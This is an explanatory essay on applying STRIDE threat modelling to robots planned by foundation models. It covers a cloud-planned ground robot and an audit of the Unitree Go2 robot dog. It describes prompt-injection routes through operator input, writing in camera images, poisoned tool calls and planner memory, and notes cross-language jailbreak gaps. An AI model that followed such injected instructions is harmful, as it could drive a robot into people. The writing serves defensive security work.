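# Threat modelling for robots whose plans come from foundation models

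## STRIDE, and robots that take their plans from a foundation model

Threat modelling means working out who might attack a system, how, with what result, and what its makers should do about it. Engineers prefer to do this before the system is built, because changing a design is cheaper than changing a product. The best-known method is STRIDE, a checklist of six kinds of threat that two Microsoft employees wrote in 1999 for the company's own software. Others have since applied it far more widely. *Toward Better Use of Cyber Threat Models in Defence Environments* gives examples from the defence sector, and the UK government's *Conducting a STRIDE-based threat analysis* sets out a workshop in which local authorities question their technology suppliers.

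Robotics engineers also use STRIDE, and the robots they work on have been changing. *SoK* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a review of security research on such machines, describes three generations. The oldest industrial robots repeat pre-programmed trajectories in surroundings arranged for them. A later generation works out its own movements from explicit mathematical models of the robot and the space around it. These robots navigate reliably but cannot connect a word such as "crate" with the object. The newest robots rely on a foundation model, a large model trained on broad data, and can accept ordinary-language instructions that no programmer anticipated.

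STRIDE was developed around conventional components, whose behaviour on a given input an engineer can usually predict from the code. A model that turns a person's words into a robot's movements is a different kind of component, and only some of the method applies to it unchanged.

### Four questions and a diagram

Adam Shostack, who ran threat modelling at Microsoft, reduces the work to four questions, which he explains in *Understanding the Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling* (2024). A team first asks "What are we working on?" and then "What can go wrong?" For each problem it finds, it asks "What are we going to do about it?" When the work is finished, it asks "Did we do a good job?"

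Shostack prefers "what are we working on?" to the common "what are we building?" because he thinks the second wording pushes a team to analyse the whole product, including parts that it finished long ago. A robot maker that replaces a keypad with a language model can therefore begin with the model and everything that passes into and out of it. "What can go wrong?" is wider than "who might attack?" and lets people who know the machine but not the jargon contribute. The answers to "what are we going to do about it?" include reducing, removing or accepting a risk, or passing it to someone else. In the Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?*, the standard for the last question is only a "good enough" job.

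Teams commonly draw a data flow diagram to establish what they are working on. *Experiences Threat Modeling at Microsoft* (Shostack, 2008) lists its four elements. A process is running code. A data store is data at rest, such as a file or a log. A data flow is information moving between other elements. An external entity is anything outside the designers' control, including people and other systems. Microsoft chose these diagrams because they are easy to understand and because many attacks on software involve data moving through a system. Its diagrams typically had between 10 and 150 elements.

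Microsoft made one addition to the standard data flow diagram, the trust boundary, a dotted line or box that marks where the level of privilege changes. On a diagram of a simple factory robot, the operator is an external entity, the control panel and the robot's controller are processes, and the log is a data store. A trust boundary runs between the operator and the panel because anyone can walk up and press a button, while the panel can start the motors.

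### The six letters

*The threats to our products* (Kohnfelder and Garg, 1999) introduced STRIDE in an internal Microsoft journal. According to Shostack + Associates' *20 Years of STRIDE*, the public could not read the article for more than a decade. The article covered operating systems, office applications, servers and web software. STRIDE stands for spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege, and each threat violates a property that a secure system should have.

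The robot examples below follow Karachristou and Clark's *Threat modelling*, part of the University of York's 2021 guidance on collaborative robots. A collaborative robot, or cobot, shares its working space with people. An operator controls it from a handheld unit called a teach pendant.

| Threat | What happens | Property lost | Robot example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Someone or something passes for another | Authentication | A rogue device imitates the teach pendant and sends the robot commands |
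| Tampering | Someone changes data, software or hardware without permission | Integrity | An intruder alters the robot's recorded state, and the operator loses control of it |
| Repudiation | Someone acts, and nobody can prove it afterwards | Non-repudiation | An intruder deletes the robot's logs |
| Information disclosure | Someone sees what they should not see | Confidentiality | A thief copies unencrypted logs |
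| Denial of service | The system becomes unavailable or unusable | Availability | An attacker triggers the emergency stop |
| Elevation of privilege | Someone gains rights beyond those they should have | Authorisation | An unauthorised user changes the robot's configuration |

The emergency stop shows how a robot differs from the products Kohnfelder and Garg had in mind. Stopping is usually the safest thing a robot can do, but under STRIDE a stop that an attacker can trigger at will is a threat. A designer who makes the robot quicker to stop may also make it easier to disable.

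In their 1999 article, Kohnfelder and Garg define a threat as any potential occurrence, "malicious or otherwise", that can have an undesirable effect on the system's resources. This includes accidents, although nearly all their examples involve an attacker. They also observe that most software security takes physical security for granted. That is a big assumption for a robot that drives around a warehouse among people and objects.

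In Microsoft's method, which Shostack calls "STRIDE per element", the analyst goes through the diagram one element at a time and asks about the threats that tend to affect elements of that type. For a data store that holds logs, for instance, the analyst asks whether someone could delete them to escape blame. *From Prompt to Physical Actuation* (2026) instead applies the six letters to each crossing of a trust boundary. Shostack's list of threats per element reflected the kinds of problem for which Microsoft issued updates, and he expected other organisations to extend or replace it.

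### A welding cell

The York guidance is a good example of STRIDE applied to a robot that has no foundation model. Karachristou and Clark, both of the University of Sheffield, analyse a cell in which a cobot does arc welding. The operator puts a part on a loading station, and the cobot carries it to the welder and brings the finished part back.

The method has six steps. The analyst first draws the system, which here includes the cobot, the welder, the station, the teach pendant, and a main computer with its own storage and a connection to the local network. The second step is to list the security requirements, of which the paper gives ten. The analyst then identifies actors, adversaries, assets and entry points, and goes through the STRIDE categories to find threats. The fifth step is to find a mitigation for each threat, and the sixth is to check whether the mitigations introduce new threats.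 For example, a camera that recognises authorised faces is also a new entry point. If a mitigation adds an entry point, the analyst repeats the process.

The search yields 53 threats to the cell, most of them familiar from office computing: stolen passwords, unsigned software, exposed ports, missing limits on login attempts. Karachristou and Clark recommend similarly familiar mitigations: continuously authenticating the operator (for example, with a wearable device), encrypting communications where this does not slow the robot down, and restricting the ports. They also recommend a measure specific to robotics, which is to limit the commands that the joints will accept so that an unauthorised user cannot make the arm damage itself or its surroundings. These limits work the same way regardless of where the command comes from.

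Karachristou and Clark reasonably take several features of the cell for granted. The commands are fixed because the pendant offers the operator only functions that the manufacturer defined. The program is repeatable, so a cell that welds the same part in the same way all day can meet the "predictability" requirement, one of ten, that the robot's behaviour "needs to be correct and predictable". The operator is known. The real cell had a single actor, and they added a developer with administrative rights only to make the example more general. They treat an attacker from the internet as a special case because cobots are typically on a local network.

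Security therefore largely means keeping unauthorised people away from the controls and the data. None of the 53 entries covers a robot that misinterprets a genuine command from its legitimate operator. The closest is a user accidentally misconfiguring the robot, which is classed as tampering.

*Challenges in the Safety-Security Co-Assurance of Collaborative Industrial Robots* (Gleirscher, Johnson and colleagues, 2020) classes STRIDE as a structured method of risk analysis, along with hazard analysis, which starts from possible accidents. It identifies reliance on expert opinion as the main limitation of all these methods. The resulting list is only as reliable as the analyst who makes it, and an analyst whose experience is with welding cells will tend to look for what goes wrong there.

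### "Take the crate to bay 3"

Now put a mobile robot with an arm in a warehouse, and let an operator say to it: "Take the crate to bay 3."

A microphone picks up the sound, and speech-recognition software turns it into text. Another program then assembles the prompt, the full input for the foundation model. The operator's six words are a small part of the prompt, which may also contain the manufacturer's standing instructions, a list of what the robot can do, a description of the scene from the cameras, and a record of earlier tasks. The foundation model, which acts as the planner, returns a plan: go to the crate, grasp it, go to bay 3, put it down. The planner has to supply whatever the plan needs that the operator left out, such as which crate to move, which route to take, and what to do if something is standing in bay 3.

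Each step in the plan names a skill, a ready-made behaviour such as "go to" or "grasp". The "go to" skill computes a path around the obstacles that the robot knows of. The controller, which is conventional software, turns that path into signals for the motors. *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (Huang, V B and colleagues, 2026) adds a feedback step. The cameras record the outcome and send it to the planner, which can then correct the plan if, for example, the crate has slipped out of the gripper.

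Gong and colleagues write the chain as a series of functions. With the time indices left out, it runs:

- o = P(s): perception turns the state of the surroundings, s, into observations, o.
- p = G(u, o): the planner turns the user's instruction, u, and the observations so far into a plan, p.
- a = Π(o, p): a policy, here the skill, turns observations and plan into an executable action, a.
- c = K(a, x): the controller turns the action into motor commands, c, that the robot can carry out from its current physical state, x.
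- x′ = E(x, c): the hardware executes the commands, which puts the robot in a new state, x′.

The second line matters for drawing trust boundaries because the instruction and the observations go into the same function. In the welding cell, commands came from the operator's pendant and measurements came from the sensors, and no sensor reading could become a command. In the warehouse, the operator's instruction and the camera observations can reach the planner in the same prompt.

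Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents*, make the same comparison in general terms. A conventional robot typically works from structured goals, sensor streams and fixed software interfaces. A robot with a foundation model may also read free speech, writing in the scene, retrieved documents, stored memories and messages from other robots. Once these enter the control loop, content that was only informative can gain what Liu and colleagues call "physical authority". They therefore place a trust boundary wherever one representation passes into a more privileged domain of decision or execution. This is close to Shostack's definition, but what crosses the boundary may be a sentence or a picture whose effect depends on how the model interprets it.

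The crate robot has several such boundaries. Speech enters from a room where others may be talking. The scene description enters from a warehouse where anyone can put down an object or hang up a sign. If the planner runs on a rented server, the prompt and the plan both cross a network. The last boundary is between plan and skill, where text becomes movement. Liu and colleagues catalogued 58 attacks from the research literature and found that 29 involved the interface through which a model's output becomes action. Cameras and other sensors were also involved in 29, some of them the same attacks. The counts reflect what researchers have chosen to study, as Liu and colleagues point out, so a heavily studied boundary need not be the most dangerous in practice.

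### Three ways to get from words to movement

The crate robot described so far has a language planner that calls skills. SayCan is a well-known example of this design. Its language model proposes actions, and the system weighs them against what the robot's skills can achieve in the current situation. The decisions can be inspected, as *Explicit Language Memory for Long-Horizon Planning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) notes, though the design depends on predefined skills.

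This dependence has security advantages. A robot whose only skills are "go to", "grasp" and "release" cannot open a valve, even if that step appears in its plan. It can still carry the wrong crate, or carry the right one into someone's path. The list of steps also gives engineers a place to add a plan check, a component separate from the planner that can refuse a plan before it reaches the motors. Liu and colleagues regard this checkpoint as a natural strength of the layered design, but warn that if the skills trust the planner by default, corrupted instructions, observations and state all converge there and pass through unchecked.

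In another design, the model writes robot code. *Code as Policies* (2023) is an early example, and *CodeGraphVLP* (2026) cites it as a forerunner. For the crate, the model might write a short program that looks up the crate's position, moves the arm to a computed height above it, closes the gripper, and tries again if the grip fails. Because the program can contain loops, conditions and arithmetic, it can express behaviour for which nobody made a skill. A person or a tool can still inspect the program before it runs, but this is harder than comparing a list of named skills with a list of permitted ones. The checker has to work out what the program will do, including how often a loop will run and what values it will send to the arm. Huang and colleagues also report that models under attack often produce code that has logical errors or calls functions that do not exist, and such code does not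 run.

A vision-language-action model, or VLA, takes camera images and the instruction and outputs movements, without using either the list or the program. *Weights or Skills?* (2026), a survey of robot learning, places the robot's competence in "frozen weights" rather than in a program that someone can inspect.

*Physical AI* (2026) explains that movements can take different forms. One method divides the range of each movement into numbered bins, so that a language model can output actions the way it outputs words. RT-2 writes the bin numbers as text, and OpenVLA assigns the bins to the least-used entries in its model's vocabulary. Another method produces the numbers directly, as a table with one row for each of H future time steps and one column for each of the d values that describe the movement at that step. The model π0 does this with a separate, smaller network, an "action expert",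 that uses the main model's processing of the images and words. If asked to take the crate to bay 3, either kind of model returns numbers for wheels and joints. An engineer can check whether these exceed a speed limit, but the output doesn't specify the robot's destination or which crate it has picked.

These designs have begun to overlap. Gong and colleagues place language models and vision-language models in the planning function G, and describe a VLA as a model that spans G and the policy Π. Many recent VLAs restore an explicit intermediate stage. A later version of π0 predicts a subtask in words before it generates movements. *Fast Plans, Faithful Actions* (2026) describes a growing group of systems in which one stage sketches a trajectory or a sequence of waypoints and another carries it out.

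Even when such a robot has a readable plan, a threat modeller has to establish that the plan governs the robot's motion before counting a check on the plan as a mitigation. In one test in *Fast Plans, Faithful Actions*, the experimenters erased the target endpoint from the plan while keeping the images, the instruction and the model's random noise fixed. The robot's actions changed by only 0.6% as much as they did when the experimenters redrew the random noise. The plan had almost no effect on the movement in that test, so a plan check would have examined something the robot barely used. This is a single result, and the paper aims to close the gap between plan and action.

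### What the classical model takes for granted

Three assumptions behind the welding cell are harder to make in the warehouse. The first is that data and commands are distinct. Kohnfelder and Garg list "running untrusted data as native code" as a sign of elevation of privilege, which assumes that an engineer can tell data from code, but a prompt mixes the operator's words with whatever else the robot has read or seen. The second is that a component behaves the same way twice. An analyst who traces one input through a conventional program learns what that input does, but a foundation model can produce different plans from the same instruction. Huang and colleagues write of the "non-deterministic failure modes" that result, which classical robotics did not have. The third is that a valid command does what its sender meant. Authentication can establish that the operator said "take the crate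 to bay 3", and authorisation that she was entitled to say it, but neither establishes which crate she meant.

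## A STRIDE analysis of a ground robot with a cloud-hosted planner

In *From Prompt to Physical Actuation*, Neha Nagaraja, Hayretdin Bahsi and Carlo da Cunha apply STRIDE to the architecture of a ground robot much like the one that fetches the crate, rather than to a particular machine. The robot takes instructions in ordinary language, and its planner is a language model that another company runs in the cloud. They know of no earlier work that used a data flow diagram to trace network attacks, attacks on perception and attacks on the language model through such a robot, from its sensors to its motors.

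### The robot, the server and everything outside

The vehicle carries its own sensors, computer and controller, but an edge server (a computer close to where the robot works) organises the planning. Five programs run on this server. The user interface accepts the operator's instruction. A vision program turns the robot's sensor data and images from a separate camera into a description of the scene. The prompt builder combines the instruction and the description with stored material to make a prompt. The interaction manager sends the prompt to the cloud model and receives the plan. The orchestrator matches the plan's steps to skills and sends commands to the robot over a wireless link. The server also stores a memory of the task and earlier planning cycles, a library of skills, and the standing prompts and safety rules.

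Nagaraja, Bahsi and da Cunha draw one trust boundary around the server and another around the robot. Five elements are outside both boundaries: the operator, the cloud model, the separate camera, a service that supplies information such as maps and weather, and the physical surroundings. They consider the boundary around the robot especially critical because data that crosses it can make the robot move.

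The surroundings are an external entity in this diagram, just as a person would be, so the analyst can record attacks in which nobody touches the robot's software. In STRIDE's terms, someone who puts up a deceptive sign is spoofing the surroundings.

The cloud model is also an external entity, because the robot's makers control neither its training nor its weights. The analysis treats it as an "untrusted advisor" and never assumes that its output is safe, correct or within the rules. *Cyber Threat Modeling of an LLM-Based Healthcare System*, a 2025 paper by two of the same three researchers, Nagaraja and Bahsi, had applied STRIDE to a medical assistant and assumed that its model's output was trustworthy. Under that assumption, an unsafe plan from a model that nobody had attacked would not count as a threat.

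### Interactions instead of elements

In the version of STRIDE per element used here, a process can suffer all six threats. A data store can suffer all except spoofing and elevation of privilege, and a data flow can suffer tampering, information disclosure and denial of service. An external entity can suffer only spoofing and repudiation. An analyst who looked at the cloud model by itself, as an external entity, would therefore ask whether something could impersonate it and whether anyone could later deny what it sent, but not whether the plan is safe. Nagaraja and Bahsi also name spoofing and repudiation as the main threats for a model that a system reaches over the internet.

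The three researchers apply STRIDE per interaction to the robot. The analyst takes a data flow that crosses a trust boundary and examines it together with the elements at its two ends. When a plan comes back from the cloud, for example, someone on the network could have replaced it on the way, or a fake server could have posed as the model. The interaction manager could also accept a plan that is correctly formatted but dangerous. That last threat is easy to miss if the analyst examines the model and the server separately, because it arises when the model produces a bad plan and the server passes it on. The researchers say they chose this method because the design has two protected domains, and assumptions change where data enters or leaves them.

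There is little evidence that either variant is better in general. Tuma and Scandariato (2018), in *Two architectural threat analysis techniques compared*, tested both on 110 students. Mbaka and Tuma (2022), in *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants*, repeated the experiment with 45 students, who worked mostly in pairs on a home monitoring system. Teams that went element by element found an average of 2.5 correct threats an hour, and on average 40% of the threats they listed were correct. For teams that went by interaction, the averages were 3.57 and 43%. These differences were not statistically significant, and in the original experiment the element-by-element variant had a small advantage. Most of the students in the replication were also new to threat modelling. The case for analysing the robot by interaction therefore depends on how well that variant suits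 its architecture.

### Three families of threat and their catalogues

STRIDE's six categories are most useful to an analyst who already has some idea of what attackers do. *From Prompt to Physical Actuation* sorts attacks into the three families used in the healthcare study and draws each family from a public catalogue.

Conventional cyber threats are attacks on computers and networks, such as stealing a password or altering a message in transit. The American non-profit MITRE catalogues them in ATT&CK. The robot analysis uses ATT&CK's Enterprise section, which has 227 techniques in the October version, but not the separate section on industrial control systems, which has 78 (MITRE, *Updates*, 2026).

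Adversarial threats are attacks on machine learning models. A typical one is an image altered so that a vision model fails to recognise a person. These threats come from a second MITRE catalogue, ATLAS, which is based on real attacks and on demonstrations by red teams, groups that attack a system to test it. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that one project with industry added or updated more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques, and that new versions of ATLAS now appear monthly.

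Conversational threats reach the language model as text or as input that is converted to text. The best known is prompt injection. The Top 10 for LLM Applications, from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), catalogues these threats. It partly overlaps with ATLAS, but when Nagaraja and Bahsi compared the two, ATLAS had no direct equivalent for two of the OWASP risks they needed: careless handling of a model's output, and excessive agency, which means that a model can do more than its task requires. Both risks matter for a robot because its plans become movements.

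The Top 10 is also a ranking, and its order changes between editions. The robot analysis uses the 2025 edition, which ranks improper output handling fifth and excessive agency sixth. OWASP (2026) published a new edition in August. Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10* lists excessive agency third and improper output handling tenth in the new edition. The ranking covers language-model software in general, but in this robot, improper output handling means failing to check a plan before the robot acts on it. A team that followed the list's order would leave that check until last.

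### The six crossings

Operators can reach the system only through the user interface. The interface can check that a message is well formed and comes from a valid account, but it cannot distinguish hostile instructions from ordinary ones, so prompt injections pass through. The attacker may be an operator or an outsider with a stolen login. An operator can also cause an injection unwittingly by uploading a file in which someone else has hidden instructions. An attacker can also alter the status reports sent back through the interface, hiding unsafe behaviour from the person who would otherwise stop the robot.

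The server sends a prompt to the cloud model and receives a plan back. The prompt exposes information even without an attack, because it sends the task, the scene, the history and the safety rules together to a company that may keep them. The researchers consider the returning plan the most consequential flow in the design. The server needs this plan to function but must treat it as untrusted, because a perfectly formatted plan can still order the robot to move at full speed in a confined space.

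A picture from the workspace camera can carry a threat from any of the three families. The threat is adversarial if someone has altered the scene so that the vision program overlooks a barrier. It is conversational if writing in the picture passes into the scene description and reaches the planner as an instruction. It is conventional if a malformed image file exploits a flaw in the image-decoding software and lets the attacker run code on the server. *From Prompt to Physical Actuation* cites a 2016 flaw in the ImageMagick library as an example. The camera is part of the site's infrastructure and the robot's operator does not control it, so the server has no independent assurance that its pictures are genuine.

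The outside information service can influence the robot in two ways. The orchestrator can query it directly, and a false map would then mislead the planning. The cloud model can also query it while working out a plan, using a tool call (a request from a model to another program). This second exchange takes place entirely on the provider's side and does not directly cross either trust boundary, but the researchers include it because its results affect the plan, and they consider it the more significant of the two. An injected instruction could also make the model send details of the task to an attacker by the same path.

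An attacker could record a genuine command on the wireless link to the robot and send it again later, when it is no longer safe. The command would have come from the right source, and its content would be unaltered. Jamming the link can also be dangerous, because a mobile robot that loses its link and has no fail-safe may continue its last action indefinitely, whereas the welding cell's emergency stop left the arm still. Sensor data travels back over the same link, including any manipulated readings and any writing captured by the robot's camera, so all three families of threat meet at this crossing.

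The robot and its surroundings exchange no messages that could be encrypted or signed. An attacker can falsify satellite positioning, create phantom obstacles for the laser scanner, disturb the motion sensors with sound, or blind the cameras. An attacker with sustained access to the machine could also insert hardware between a camera and the onboard computer and change the images before any software can check them.

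### Three routes to the motors

The analysis traces three attacks from end to end, each based on published ones, to show how a problem at one crossing becomes movement at another. A list organised by crossing does not show this.

The shortest attack route starts with the operator's message. A hostile instruction passes through the user interface, and the prompt builder adds the scene, the history and the safety rules. The combined prompt then goes to the cloud model. If the hostile instruction overrides the rules, the model returns a plan that sends the robot towards an obstacle or into a restricted area. The interaction manager relays the plan to the orchestrator, which finds the matching skills and issues the commands.

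Every program on the server has worked as designed, but the design lacks a "semantic firewall", the researchers' term for an independent check of meaning. Nothing between the user interface and the robot checks whether the plan is safe, so safety depends entirely on the model's training to refuse harmful requests, which the attacker is trying to defeat. The evidence for this route is good, since two research projects, RoboPAIR and BadRobot, had already used such instructions to make robots act harmfully.

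The researchers also draw this route as an attack tree, a diagram that breaks an attacker's goal down into the conditions for reaching it. The attack succeeds only if three conditions hold: the hostile instruction gets in, the model turns it into an unsafe plan, and no check stops the plan. Preventing any one of them is enough. The designer has the most control over the third, because a designer cannot recognise every hostile sentence in advance and has little control over how a rented model responds to one.

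An attacker who cannot reach the user interface may be able to use the camera instead, by placing writing or a specially prepared image where the camera will record it. The vision program describes the picture in words, the prompt builder adds the description to the prompt, and the planner may follow the attacker's words as if the operator had sent them. The flaw is that the design turns images into text and gives that text to a component that takes instructions as text. In conventional perception, an altered image can cause only a wrong classification, though that can still be dangerous, since a robot that overlooks a barrier may drive into it. With the planner, the same image can also change the robot's goal.

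The remaining attack route is the outside information service. An attacker who has compromised the service plants a false notice, for example that a safety rule no longer applies in part of the site. The cloud model consults the service while planning and bases its plan on the notice. The server receives what looks like an ordinary plan and has no record that the model consulted anything. The flaw is that the robot's operator cannot see or check the model's tool call.

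The evidence for the camera and tool-call routes is less direct. The cited attacks worked against models that read images and against applications built on language models, and the researchers infer that similar attacks would work against a moving robot. Experiments with signs and images in front of real robots bear on whether that inference is correct.

All three routes pass through the cloud model and then over the wireless link, so a plan check placed just before the link would lie on all of them. It would cover even the hidden tool call, because it would examine the plan and would not need to know what the model had read. If the check relied on the same scene description as the model, though, it could miss a plan that is dangerous only because that description is false.

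### One missing record, and a memory that keeps too much

Repudiation is possible at every crossing because the design has no tamper-evident log, a record that would show whether someone had altered it. Neither the server's programs nor the robot keeps such a record of the instructions, prompts, plans and sensor data they handle. The cloud provider supplies no proof of what its model returned, and the camera's pictures arrive without signed timestamps.

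Suppose the crate robot drives into someone. The operator may have given a bad instruction, or the planner may have turned a good instruction into a bad plan. Someone may have put up a misleading sign or altered the command on its way to the robot. Without reliable logs, investigators cannot tell these causes apart. An honest operator may also need the logs to show that the robot did not do what she asked.

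One log design for the whole system is also safer than relying on analysts to notice the problem at each crossing. Mbaka and Tuma report that the students in both experiments found fewer threats of repudiation and elevation of privilege than of the other four kinds. Even a good log on the server could contain only the prompt and the plan, and not a notice that the model read in between, unless the provider supplied a record of the model's tool calls.

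The server does keep one kind of record, its memory of the task and earlier planning cycles. Each of the three routes runs from injection to movement within a single cycle, but if hostile text gets into this memory, or into the standing prompts and rules, the prompt builder may retrieve it again in later cycles. A planted message about bay 3 could then affect later deliveries without further action from the attacker. Changing the stolen password would not help, because the text would remain until someone found and deleted it.

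*From Prompt to Physical Actuation* covers this danger in a single paragraph, after the three routes, and its method helps explain why. The six crossings account for 14 of the 26 data flows in the diagram. They exclude the traffic between the prompt builder and the memory, which never leaves the server's trust boundary. Nagaraja and Bahsi had stated the general rule in their healthcare study that analysts trust the components inside a boundary and concentrate on the data that crosses it. But the prompt builder handles text from outside, and once that text is in the memory, it is on the trusted side and can still act as an instruction. An analyst using STRIDE per element would examine the memory, since tampering is one of the four threats the method lists for a data store. A team using STRIDE per interaction should therefore examine the data stores separately.

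### Gaps in the analysis

Some of the analysis's limits are deliberate. The researchers assume that nobody has altered the cloud model, so poisoned training data and hidden triggers are out of scope. They consider one robot, not a group that exchanges messages, and exclude attackers who start with privileged access or have the resources of a state. They have not tested the analysis on a physical robot, and they name such a test and the study of systems with several agents as the next steps.

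The missing check and the missing logs are therefore flaws in an architecture they drew, and a given product may have one or both. An engineer can use their work to decide what to look for in a real robot, but not to estimate how many robots have these flaws.

The analysis does not rank threats by likelihood or propose specific countermeasures. Its published table is a selection that covers only three crossings: the user interface, the cloud model and the wireless link. By a count of its labels, 26 of its 38 entries are purely conventional threats, such as stolen credentials, intercepted traffic, flooded connections and faulty firmware. Much of the work of securing such a robot is therefore evidently familiar to any security team. But the table does not show whether the team should start with the firmware or with the 11 entries that involve conversational threats.

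Considering risk early can change which threats a team finds. In *Finding security threats that matter*, Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues used industrial case studies to compare two versions of STRIDE, including one in which analysts consider risk from the start. Participants found the same number of threats in a given time with either version, but those using the risk-first version found twice as many high-priority threats.

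The risks of a new kind of robot are still difficult to estimate. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* notes that practitioners rank prompt injection first even though recorded incidents are relatively few. Cunningham and Dotter describe how ATLAS now lets users filter its techniques by maturity, which helps separate established attacks from emerging ones. But ATLAS covers AI systems of all kinds, and an attack well established against chatbots may be untried against a robot. The researchers also expect priorities to differ between types of robot. A drone is harder to tamper with by hand than a ground vehicle, but its radio link is longer and more exposed.

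Variation from run to run is missing altogether. In the attack tree, the model either returns an unsafe plan or does not. If the same hostile instruction produces an unsafe plan only on some runs, the tree's three conditions become probabilities, and the chance of unsafe movement is their product:

P(unsafe movement) = P(instruction gets in) × P(unsafe plan, if it gets in) × P(no check stops the plan, if it is unsafe)

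With a foundation model, the middle term can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and estimating it takes repeated trials. Under the "untrusted advisor" assumption, the model may return anything, so an analyst can list the threats without knowing how often it returns something dangerous. That frequency matters when the team decides which threats to deal with first or checks whether a countermeasure has worked.

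The trust-boundary crossings also depend on where the planner runs. If the model runs on the robot, attackers can no longer intercept prompts on the way to the cloud. But the plan then passes from the planner to the controller inside a single trust boundary, so an analyst who examines only crossings could skip the step at which text becomes movement. To avoid this, the team would have to draw another boundary around the planner, which Liu and colleagues' definition of a trust boundary already requires.

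### STRIDE applied, with one awkward fit

Nagaraja, Bahsi and da Cunha present their work as a systematic application of STRIDE to an architecture that nobody had analysed in this way, and "not as a new threat-modeling methodology". That is fair, since the diagram, the boundaries and the six threat categories are all standard, and most of the new threats fit one of the categories easily. Prompt injection is mainly tampering, a model that reveals its standing instructions is disclosing information, and a planner that calls skills beyond its task is elevating its privileges. The researchers' main addition is to make physical safety an objective alongside confidentiality, integrity and availability. They found no single catalogue that covers the whole robot and leave creating one to future research.

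An unsafe plan from a model that nobody has attacked fits STRIDE less well. The researchers class it as tampering, although nobody has tampered with anything. The welding cell analysis did the same with accidental misconfiguration, while other researchers have added categories to STRIDE for such cases. The label matters because the usual remedies for tampering, digital signatures and integrity checks, would let the unsafe plan through. They verify only that the plan reached the robot exactly as the model produced it.

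## Ten vulnerabilities in a commercial robot dog

The ground robot in *From Prompt to Physical Actuation* exists only as a diagram, whereas *Beyond Model Jailbreak* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025) audits a commercial one, the four-legged Unitree Go2, from its Bluetooth radio to its USB port. The team, from Shandong University and City University of Hong Kong, chose the Go2 because it is widely used, fairly cheap and open to developers. They think research on such robots focuses too much on jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a language model past its safety training. Only one of the ten vulnerabilities they found involves the language model.

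The Go2 depends on a phone app and on Unitree's cloud servers. A new owner sets the robot up over Bluetooth. The app connects to the robot, gives it the Wi-Fi password, and registers the owner with the cloud. After that, the app sends movement commands and receives video over a live connection. The robot also has a voice module and a language model for conversation.

### What the auditors examined

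The audit divides the robot into three domains based on its construction. The "sensors and control modules" include the radios, cameras and motors. The "core components" are the language model, the phone app, the onboard computers and the cloud services. The "external expansion interfaces" are the ports through which developers attach equipment or repair the software.

The auditors recorded Bluetooth and network traffic, reverse-engineered the Android app, sent altered requests to the cloud, and probed the ports. They tested the language model by giving it equivalent prompts in English and Chinese. They group their findings by domain rather than by STRIDE category, but nine of the ten are easy to assign to one. The first five in the table belong to the sensors and control modules, the next four to the core components, and the last to the expansion interfaces.

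| Weakness | Entry point | What the attacker gains | STRIDE category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every Go2 and every copy of the app share one encryption key | Bluetooth range | Can read and forge set-up messages for any unit | Information disclosure, spoofing |
| The app's greeting to the robot is always the same | Bluetooth range | Passes for the owner's app | Spoofing |
| Only the shared key protects the Wi-Fi password | Bluetooth range | Access to the owner's network | Information disclosure |
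| The app accepts any server's certificate | The network between phone and cloud | Can read and alter traffic, including login tokens | Spoofing, tampering, information disclosure |
| The remote login has a factory password that nobody has to change | The robot's local network | Full access to the robot's computer | Spoofing, elevation of privilege |
| The model's safeguards work in English but not in Chinese | Conversation with the robot | Insults and unsafe dialogue | No clear fit |
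| The phone app passes on commands without checking their source | Another app on the owner's phone | Can forge movement commands | Spoofing, elevation of privilege |
| The cloud accepts whoever claims an unowned robot first | Bluetooth range, then anywhere | Ownership of a new or reset robot | Spoofing, elevation of privilege |
| The cloud releases a robot from its owner without proof from the robot | A compromised app or a recorded request | Can lock the owner out and claim the robot | Spoofing, denial of service |
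| The firmware is unprotected | A USB cable | Can copy or replace the robot's software | Information disclosure, tampering |

The audit is inconsistent about its fifth finding. The overview mentions a fallback to obsolete Wi-Fi encryption, while the detailed account and the results table describe the factory password.

None of the ten vulnerabilities is primarily a repudiation threat, probably because auditors looking for ways into a robot have little reason to report a missing log. The omission still matters to an owner, because a login with the factory password triggers no warning.

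### What classical STRIDE would find

The Go2's faults closely resemble the stolen passwords, unsigned software and exposed ports that Karachristou and Clark listed for the welding cell, which had no foundation model. Even without knowing that the robot could talk, an analyst would find the first three of the Go2's faults by asking the usual questions about its Bluetooth link, such as whether someone could impersonate the app or read the traffic.

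Five of the ten weaknesses concern setting up the robot or establishing who owns it. The six crossings in *From Prompt to Physical Actuation* describe a robot that is already at work, and none of them is first set-up or a repair port. A team that drew the Go2 the same way could miss these five weaknesses even if it applied all six STRIDE categories correctly. STRIDE needs no new category for them, but the diagram has to show the robot as it is out of the box, after a factory reset, and on the repair bench.

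### How an attacker gets past a well-behaved planner

Suppose the crate robot has a planner that refuses every harmful instruction and a plan check that examines every plan. If the robot also has the Go2's factory password, an attacker on the warehouse network can log in to its computer and change the programs that control its movement. This attack bypasses both safeguards because it doesn't use a harmful instruction or plan.

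The joint limits that Karachristou and Clark recommended for the cobot would help against a forged command. For example, another app on the phone can send a movement command through the Go2's app, and the robot cannot tell that command from the owner's. But Huang, Li and colleagues warn that someone with full access to the robot's computer can also disable its safety systems. Joint limits survive such an attack only if they are kept where the attacker cannot change them.

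The auditors consider protecting the firmware the most consequential repair because anyone who can replace the robot's software can undo every improvement built on top of it. They also recommend giving each robot a different key, requiring both sides to prove their identity during set-up, checking certificates properly, and storing a secret in each robot that the cloud can use to verify ownership. For the language model, they recommend applying the same safeguards in all languages and separating conversation from movement.

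There is a good case for fixing the conventional weaknesses first. The shared key works every time on every Go2, whereas a malicious instruction may work on only some runs. Engineers also know how to fix a shared key, but there is no known way to make a language model refuse every harmful request.

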